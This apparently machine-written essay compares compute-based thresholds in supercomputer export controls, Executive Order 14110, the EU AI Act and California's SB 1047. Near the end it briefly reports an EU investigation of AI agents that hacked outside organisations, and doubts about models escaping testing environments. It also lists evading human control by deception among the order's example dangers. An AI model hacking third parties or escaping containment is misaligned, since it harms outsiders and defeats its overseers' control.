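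Tier 3 had another threshold, 2,000 MTOPS, for military buyers and weapons programmes. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen that figure, since their own study had found that machines twice as fast could not be controlled. The exporter also had to apply a descriptive test, deciding whether a buyer was military or civilian. Some industry and government officials thought exporters could not tell, particularly in China, without information only the government had. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million after computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. By then Congress had required exporters to notify Commerce of every tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, so that officials could object within ten days. In October 2000 Commerce dropped the military-civilian distinction and applied one number to all tier 3 buyers.

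### The price of each revision

In the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, Congress made it harder to raise the performance level at which exporters had to notify the government. The President first had to report on whether other countries sold computers between the old and new levels, on every military use of such computers, and on how those uses would affect national security. The new level then took effect only after about 180 days, which Congress later shortened to 60, whereas a change to the licensing threshold could take effect immediately.

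The two numbers soon diverged. Commerce raised the licence line to 28,000 in October 2000, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the 180-day waiting period ended on 26 February 2001. The notification level then rose to 28,000, but the licence line was already 85,000. The notification level rose to 85,000 on 20 March, 22 days later, according to the chronology in *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration.

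Officials kept up this pace partly by skipping analysis that the Act required. The President's report of August 2000 covered 22 military applications, although the study it relied on listed 172 that ran on computers at or below the new threshold. Defense officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for an independent review. For the increase to 190,000, the administration relied on industry's forecast that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. Commerce did not formally study foreign suppliers because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that, of the ten manufacturers named in the President's report, only Unisys was making such a server when the auditors contacted them. Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough.

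Officials also had to find every place where the regulations used a number. For years they raised the main thresholds without changing a figure of 500 MTOPS in a provision on licence applications. In the 2006 rule, they acknowledged that they had "repeatedly overlooked" it. Old thresholds also added to the inspection workload. In January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, and some of those computers were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

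Setting the threshold took little work, and officials revised it often, because they mostly estimated what manufacturers were about to sell and did not determine what a hostile military could do with it. This kept the threshold workable, but by 2002 it indicated little about danger, which was the reason for having it. Commerce could reasonably argue that an unenforceable control protects no one, but that argument supports dropping the control as much as raising the threshold.

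### Why Commerce changed the unit

The Stanford researchers had already concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor benchmark. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. In December 1997 a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Raising the threshold could not correct this, because two machines with the same rating might differ greatly in performance.

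The formula also gave credit for the wrong kind of work. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at because they handle sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated their capacity for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. Ordinary machines therefore looked like the specialised "vector" supercomputers that mattered most to weapons laboratories. (A vector processor applies one instruction to many numbers at once.)

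The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies the total by 0.9 for a vector machine or 0.3 for any other. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a teraflop being a trillion operations a second. A vector machine that peaks at one teraflop scores 0.9 WT, which is above the new threshold of 0.75 WT. Any other machine with the same peak scores 0.3 WT and would need a peak of 2.5 teraflops to reach the threshold. The weights come from a rough comparison of how the two types performed on representative tasks.

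Diver doubted that drafters could improve one quality of a rule without worsening another. But by the bureau's account, the new formula was easier to calculate and also matched the law's purpose more closely. Both improvements were possible because the old formula had become outdated. Diver's tradeoff did apply to the alternatives officials had considered, since formulas that included memory and connection speeds were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

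Changing the unit took far longer than changing the value ever did. The United States needed the agreement of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. It proposed the new threshold to them in April 2005, they agreed in December, and the American rule took effect in April 2006, more than ten years after the Stanford study. The President's report to Congress did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 Act, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

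### One order, two definitions

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on their most powerful AI models, which it called "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the order's two definitions of the term.

| | Descriptive definition | Interim test for reporting |
|---|---|---|
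| General-purpose models | Trained on broad data, usually by self-supervision; at least tens of billions of parameters; useful in many contexts; performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so | Trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Biological models | No separate provision | Trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations |
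| Examples of danger | Helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; evading human control by deception | None |
| When a developer can apply it | After training and testing | Before training |

Self-supervised training doesn't require anyone to label the data by hand. The descriptive definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using its dangerous abilities.

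The interim test probably covered some models that the description did not. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences would probably fail the description's requirements of broad data and use in many contexts, however dangerous it was. The interim test would cover it above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The 10,000 chips in the first section's example, which need 116 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, would pass 10^23 in under three hours. The drafters evidently thought that a biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller scale, and a separate threshold let them cover such models without describing the danger.

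### Why the description was not enough

The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" these models, so a company had to know whether the order covered it before its model existed. Nobody can measure a model's performance at dangerous tasks before training it. Even after training, competent evaluators could disagree about whether a developer could "easily" modify it to perform well at those tasks. Training compute avoids both problems because it is a number that a developer can estimate from its plans.

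Each company would also have decided for itself whether it met the description and, as in New York, officials would have had little evidence to judge whether a developer that sent no report was right. With the number, the government could learn about a large model first and assess its abilities later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the same institute, recommends using compute this way, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the threshold. Covering a harmless model by mistake is easier to accept when the duty is light, because the developer only has to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, since the government may never hear of it.

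The number was also a stopgap. The order directed Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting, and the number applied only until it did. Commerce could therefore have done more than adjust the figure. It could have used other criteria altogether, within the legal limits on what an agency may decide for itself.

The description gave Commerce a purpose to judge any later number against. For the supercomputer controls, GAO had complained for years that the administration never made clear which national security interests the MTOPS levels protected. With the description, anyone reviewing a new AI threshold could have asked whether it still covered models that make it much easier to build a biological weapon.

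The order's unit of measurement might also have caused trouble. Developers and researchers have no agreed way of measuring training compute, and most estimates count only the last full pre-training run, in which a model learns from its main body of data. The interim test did not specify whether to add later stages such as fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular uses. If developers moved more of their computing into those stages, Commerce would have had to decide what to count as well as where to set the threshold. It would also have had to decide how to count operations on short numbers, which make up most of the computation in AI training. Commerce stopped counting these operations in supercomputers in 2006 because they exaggerated what a machine could do for a weapons laboratory.

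### The revision that never came

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had also run the MTOPS controls, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that were training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The rule was the bureau's first attempt to set its own technical conditions, and it kept the order's general threshold. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

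When the order ended, the interim test had existed for 448 days, a little under 15 months. Commerce had typically changed its MTOPS value at about that age (the median value lasted 13 months), so the short life of the AI number doesn't show that it needed no updating. We also can't know whether the bureau would have updated it regularly, or what evidence it would have used.

The MTOPS revisions show that officials can relax a threshold quickly, but not that they can tighten one quickly. Commerce raised the MTOPS threshold every time, and no agency tightened the threshold in Executive Order 14110 either. Each MTOPS increase freed exporters from some licensing, and the 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. An AI threshold might need to rise as more companies can afford large training runs, but it might need to fall as training becomes more efficient and smaller runs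 produce dangerous models. Lowering it would impose duties on companies that had none, and they would have good reason to resist.

Supercomputer export controls also applied to far more cases than a frontier AI threshold does. If writing each of the eight MTOPS values had cost $5 million, as in the invented example in the first section, and the example's other figures had stayed the same, the rule would have broken even with the standard at about 108 cases. Commerce received 459 licence applications in fiscal year 1995 alone, so even revisions at that price would have been worth their cost. Few companies train frontier models, since in 2024 a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. When so few companies share the benefit, frequent revisions are harder to justify on legal costs alone unless each one is cheap. The MTOPS revisions were cheap because officials skipped much of the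 analysis.

In January 2001 President Clinton said that he favoured ending the computer controls because no meaningful measure of computing power was available, but he kept them because the 1998 Act required it. The House rejected a repeal of the Act's computer provisions in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207, and the controls survived long enough for officials to replace the unit of measurement. No act of Congress required the AI threshold, so a new President could remove it on his first day.

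## The EU AI Act: a presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, uses a number only as evidence that a model meets a test expressed in words. The Act defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The company can try to disprove this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model that took far less computing to train.

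A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops such a model and offers it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation unless they release their models under a free and open-source licence. If a model has systemic risk, its provider loses this exemption and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The 10^25 threshold helps determine which providers have these extra duties.

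### Two ways into the class

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This definition is a standard, and its content changes without amendment because each more capable model raises the level that later models must reach to qualify.

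A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but a lower total does not show that it lacks them. A model below the threshold that matched the leading models would belong to the class by definition, though its developer would probably not have to report it. *Article 52* bases the duty to notify on a standard, giving a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the capability test or the provider learns that it will. The Commission has chosen to apply this duty as a rule. Until it adopts more criteria, its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recognise only two triggers for notification, crossing 10^25 operations and heavily modifying a model that is already in the class.

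The Commission uses seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to add a model below the threshold: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The criterion on evaluations also covers how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, and the Commission has said that these can be decisive for the models underlying AI agents. Like the court in *Tunkl*, the legislators listed what matters without weighting the factors. The list also contains a second presumption, that a model has a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

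The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. The extra duties start when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal.

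Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the class by crossing 10^25 operations. That provider can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it has no case if its model is among the best in the world at the time. Even if the model is far behind the leaders three years later, and the reason for treating it as a systemic risk has weakened or gone, the article sets out no procedure for removing it from the class. The Commission could agree to reassess the model, but it does not have to.

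### Arguing against the number

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It can show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, using benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. Alternatively, the provider can concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a provider that needs safeguards still has a risk to manage. Executive Order 14110 treated safeguards the same way.

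The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 operations should find it easier to rebut the presumption than one at 10^26. Before refusing, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it see the file and hear its reply. The extra duties apply throughout this process. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the same model later under Annex XIII.

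The EU's presumption is much closer to a rule than to a standard, because a provider has to comply first and then meet a demanding test to prove an exception. In the first section's invented example, the rule cost an average of $40,000 a case to apply and the standard $400,000. Suppose that a presumption costs the same as the rule unless the provider contests it, and that a contest adds $2.2 million, the cost of full advice and adjudication under the standard. The presumption is then cheaper to apply than the standard if fewer than about one provider in six contests it. Strict conditions for rebuttal help keep that share low, but they also leave more harmless models in the class.

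Under the Act, a dangerous model below the threshold will probably stay misclassified for longer than a harmless model above it. The provider of the harmless model has both the evidence to contest the classification and a reason to present it. The Commission has to notice the dangerous model without having been notified of it, gather evidence about it and justify a designation, though its scientific panel may help.

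### Why a number, and why 10^25

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous, the European Parliament proposed duties for everyone who built what it called foundation models, with no compute threshold. Parliament and the member states added the threshold during their final negotiations, which ended in a political agreement that December. An earlier draft of the agreed text, kept online by the search-software company Algolia, already has the same structure as the law, under different article numbers. *Article 52a* contains the capability test, the presumption at 10^25 operations and the Commission's power to designate, and *Article 52b* contains the duty to notify and the right to object.

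EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles and help courts interpret them. Recital 111 of the AI Act gives the reasons for using compute. The full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after it is on the market, while compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for those capabilities when the Act entered into force. Recital 112 adds that developers plan large training runs and reserve computing well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. The same reasoning applied to Executive Order 14110.

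The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold of 10^25 operations was meant "to capture the most advanced models". It adds that a training run of that size then cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies developed such models. The threshold was therefore near the top of the market at the end of 2023, when public estimates put very few models above it. Neither the recital nor the Commission's explanation ties it to a particular danger, such as a level of computing at which models begin to help people make weapons. The American order of October 2023 had set a threshold ten times higher, and the recitals don't explain why Europe chose a lower one.

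The recital calls 10^25 an "initial" threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes limited parts of a law without a new vote on the whole. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if they extend the period. Six months is about as long as the waiting period that Congress imposed in 1998 on changes to the computer notification level, but the Commission doesn't have to report on every military or other use of the models it would release from the presumption.

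The European Commission has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Recital 111 names two developments that might call for a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies cross it with models that are no longer exceptional, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission has said that it may change the value or add thresholds so that the test continues to single out the most advanced models. That aim favours raising the threshold as the leading developers' training runs grow, but a higher threshold could exclude models as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023.

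### Which operations count

Providers could not apply the presumption until someone decided which computing to count. Recital 111 includes computing used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model), as long as the purpose was to improve the model's capabilities before release. That leaves many cases open. The Commission's research service assembled a pool of experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six reports, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). After that work began, the Commission held a month of public consultation. It published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

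The Commission's general principle is that providers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then settles the most common doubts:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning by the provider | Evaluations and safety testing that do not improve the model |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
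| Training any existing model whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training |

If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Some of the other rules on what counts are harder to justify by the general principle. The compute used to train a parent model does not count toward the total for a smaller model that learns from it, even though the parent contributes a great deal to the smaller model's capabilities. The smaller model may therefore stay under the threshold. The Commission may have had practical reasons for this exclusion, since the parent can belong to another company that keeps its figures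 secret. The Commission has also said that the list of exclusions may change.

All operations count equally, whatever the length of the numbers involved. The Biden order did not say whether they should, and the 2006 formula for supercomputers did not count them equally.

Providers can estimate the total from the model's design, using the first section's formula of six operations per parameter per token, or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, the first section's 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 in about 23 days. Providers must make an estimate before the main training run starts. If it exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and report the figure to two significant digits, with the method they used. Otherwise, they must keep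 monitoring their computing use for as long as they develop the model.

An estimate may be off by up to 30% as long as it is the provider's best judgment. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the permitted error. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The provider makes the estimate itself, and the Commission can demand documents but has no independent count of the operations. The New York law has a similar but more serious weakness, because a manager's recollection is much harder to check than a developer's records of chips and running times.

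### A second number for "general-purpose"

These provisions apply only to general-purpose models, so a company also has to know whether its model is one. The Act defines the term with a standard, under which the model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks, and wanted a test that small companies could check easily. Under the indicator it chose, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

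The 10^23 figure has less legal force than 10^25. It has exceptions both above and below it, and nobody has to rebut it in a formal procedure. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose because it does only one thing, while a model below 10^23 is general-purpose if it turns out to be unusually versatile. Companies also count operations differently for this figure, including only those that directly adjusted the model's parameters.

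The figure of 10^23 operations comes from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that their training had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The parameter and compute tests can give different results even for these models, since one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23 operations and one with 600 million is above it. The choice of examples also affected the figure. The Commission had proposed a lower value in its public consultation, and raised it after removing models that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained purely for research.

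### A firm that modifies somebody else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the company used more than a third as much compute for its further training as went into the original model.

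Suppose a firm that makes hospital software downloads the hypothetical model from the first section, which has 200 billion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. The firm trains it further on 50 billion tokens of medical text. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10^22 operations. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of the original total, or 4 × 10^24 operations, which is about 67 times as much. The firm is therefore not a provider and has no duties under this part of the Act, but the original developer still does.

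The firm would cross the line with about 3.3 trillion tokens. If it used four trillion, it would perform 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The presumption of high-impact capabilities would then carry over to the modified model, although the firm's own computing was less than half of 10^25. The firm would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. Its documentation and its summary of training data would only have to cover what it had changed. The firm could also argue that the new model is less capable than the most advanced models, which might well be true if it had become better at medicine but worse at everything else.

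The same arithmetic gives odder results when the original model is below 10^25:

| Original model | Firm's additional training | A third of the original | Is the firm a provider? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^24 | No | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No | 1.1 × 10^25 |

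In the third row, neither company used 10^25 operations itself, but the firm crosses the threshold because it has to count the training of the model it started from. In the last row, the total is the same, but the firm does not meet the one-third test for becoming a provider, and the original developer did none of the extra training. On these numbers alone, nobody has to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations. The Commission could still treat the firm as a provider, because the one-third test is only an indicator, or designate the model once it learned of it.

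The Commission made the test relative so that it would treat modifiers of small and large models alike. Training on a given amount of data takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed number would have covered some modifiers only because they chose a large model. But the relative test allows very large modifications to the largest models. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, a firm could add 1.5 × 10^26 without meeting the test, which is fifteen times the amount at which a new model is presumed dangerous. A firm that doesn't know the original total and cannot estimate it has to use a third of 10^25 instead, about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that is one-fiftieth of the relative limit, and the firm would be held to it because the original developer kept the total secret.

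Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while adding little to the total compute. The Commission expects few modifications to meet its compute test at present, and describes the test as a provision for a future in which companies use more compute to modify models.

### Whether the presumption gives legal certainty

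The European Commission gave legal certainty as the aim of the guidelines when it published them (*Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Legal certainty is a principle of EU law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can annul even EU legislation that violates it. In *Gondrand Frères* (1981), a case about import charges, the Court held that a law imposing such charges must be clear and precise, so that people can know their obligations without ambiguity and act accordingly. The principle also generally prevents a law from taking effect before its publication.

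Legal certainty does not require a rule in Kaplow's sense. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that penalised pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the phrase. The Court upheld the directive, partly because the concept was already well established in the legal systems of the member states. By contrast, no court had interpreted "high-impact capabilities" before 2024, and the term's meaning depends on what other companies have built. If the capability test stood alone, a provider would have a better legal certainty argument than the shipping organisations had, though the Court might still find the definition clear enough for expert companies with lawyers.

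The presumption removes the problem for most companies. A start-up that trains a model with 10^22 operations can be confident that it has nothing to notify, and a company planning a run of 10^26 knows long before it starts training that it must notify. Kaplow's argument about behaviour applies here too, because a company that knows its duties in advance can prepare evaluations and security while it trains. Designation is less predictable, but it still gives fair notice. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider, so no provider can be bound by them without knowing it.

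A company near the line gets much less certainty. It has to interpret a list of which computation counts, apply a 30% margin, and decide whether modifying somebody else's model has made it a provider. The Commission can revise the list without Parliament. The guidelines bind neither providers nor the Court of Justice, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies can still learn from them how the Commission will act, and since the Commission is the only enforcer of these duties, that is most of what a company needs to know. But a court could disagree with the Commission, and fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

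A provider that wants to rebut the presumption is in the worst position. It has to compare its model with the most advanced ones on the day it notifies the Commission, when rivals may be about to release better models, and it can only guess what "manifestly" means. Published decisions would help, but Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons, and the Commission's duty to give them to the provider comes only from general principles of EU law.

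### The position in late 2026

The threshold was still 10^25 operations in late November 2026. Parliament and the Council had amended the Act that summer through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems. They could have changed the threshold then, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 51.

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. No designation or successful rebuttal was well documented by late November 2026, though some may have occurred. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. The list would show any designations, but the Commission does not appear to have published it. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether companies accept the presumption because it fits their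 models, because contesting it seems hopeless, or because most of them would comply anyway.

The last explanation has some support. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties, and its AI Office held technical discussions with them during the year before enforcement began, when the duties applied but the Commission could not fine anybody. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

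The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). At the end of that month, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that the AI Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published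 detailed summaries of their training data, a duty that applies to general-purpose models whether or not they reach the 10^25 threshold.

In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The doubts arise because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission otherwise interprets the Act broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and a company that uses a model internally has placed it on the market if that use is essential to a service it sells. A model that had only been tested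 might still fall outside the Act, however many operations were used to train it.

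## California's SB 1047: a capability clause added and removed

In 2024, California's legislators began with a combination of compute threshold and capability test similar to the EU's, then dropped the capability test. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no company had to apply the bill's test for which models it covered. Legislators rewrote that test several times in seven months, and committee staff recorded many of the reasons.

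### From a benchmark comparison to a price

The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models". Wiener's first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Industry practice and standard-setting organisations would determine how to make this comparison. A model that fell short on one benchmark still qualified if it had "otherwise similar general capability".

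By 16 April the drafters had simplified the definition. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended that day, a model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would compare performance using benchmarks "commonly used" for the most advanced models. The drafters had deleted the reference to standard-setting organisations. They had also agreed to remove the words "in 2024" from the compute threshold, because they might have limited it to models trained that year. The Senate passed the bill with this definition in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

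On 5 June the California Legislature published an amended version without the performance clause. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing was worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company with its own chips would therefore use the market price of renting them, whatever it had spent. The final text, which the Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, used the prices at the start of training. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

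### Why the two clauses work in opposite directions

The performance clause was an alternative to the compute threshold, so it could only add models to the bill's coverage, while the cost floor that replaced it was a further condition and could only remove them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that legislators had replaced a protection against covering too few models with one against covering too many.

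The performance clause was meant to keep the law from missing models that, thanks to better algorithms, needed less computing to be as capable. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations matched an earlier one that needed 10^26, the clause would have covered it without an amendment. The level in the EU's capability test rises with the most advanced models, but California's clause was tied to 2024. As the computing needed to reach the 2024 level kept falling, the clause would eventually have covered models that were ordinary for their time.

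The cost floor guarded against covering too many models as computing became cheaper. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so the floor would have excluded almost nobody at first. If the price of computing halved, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost $75 million. The model would then fall below the $100 million floor and not be covered, even though it exceeded the compute threshold.

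### Deciding before a run of 3 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer plans to train a model from scratch in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the final text, the developer knows that the bill does not cover the model because this figure is below 10^26, and doesn't need to work out the cost.

Under the May text, the developer also had to predict how well its model would perform and compare that with the performance of a 2024 model trained on more than 10^26 operations. That 2024 model might be hypothetical, since Wiener said in a statement for the committee hearing on 2 April 2024 that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations. Efficiency also improves within a year, so models trained with the same amount of computing in January and December 2024 might perform differently. The clause did not specify which to use.

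One rough method is to assume that performance depends on the number of operations multiplied by training efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 are equivalent to 3 × 10^25 × g² operations in 2024, which reaches 10^26 when g is about 1.83. Researchers can only estimate the true rate, so the table uses three invented rates.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed in 2026 to match 10^26 in 2024 | Operations needed in 2028 | Does the May text cover 3 × 10^25 in 2026? |
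|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

The threshold depends on a rate that the developer cannot look up, and it becomes more uncertain over time. The highest estimate is four times the lowest in 2026 and 16 times the lowest in 2028. At the fastest rate, the clause would have covered training runs as small as 1.2 × 10^24 operations by 2028, which would cost about $1.2 million at 2024 prices. Startups therefore had some reason to worry about the clause, even though it was aimed at the largest developers.

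A wrong guess could also have serious consequences for the developer, because it had to put its safeguards in place before training began. The April text excused some good-faith mistakes if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. But that provision applied to mistakes about an exemption for harmless models and did not mention mistakes about whether a model was covered. Companies that rented out large computing clusters faced the same uncertainty. They had to check the identity of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and under the performance clause they would have had to estimate how much that was.

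Under the final text, a developer who fine-tunes someone else's covered model using exactly 3 × 10^25 operations meets the fine-tuning threshold. The run would cost about $30 million at 2024 prices, above the $10 million floor, so the result would be a new covered model unless the price of computing had fallen by about two-thirds. The May text treated any modified copy as a "derivative model", which was exempt from most of the duties.

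### Who objected to the capability tests

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the definition in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the coalition's complaint that there was "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". The coalition also predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and said that a definition based on size would burden large, responsible models and miss small, dangerous ones.

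No single amendment could have met all these objections. The performance clause caused much of the uncertainty, but the drafters had included it to keep the definition from becoming obsolete, and it was the only part of the definition that could cover smaller models. Deleting it made the definition clearer but did not address the coalition's other complaints.

The committee's staff agreed that the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". The February text had included a vague answer, but the drafters had deleted it. Wiener promised to make it easier to tell which models the bill covered, but the definition that the Senate passed in May still did not name any benchmark or an organisation to choose one.

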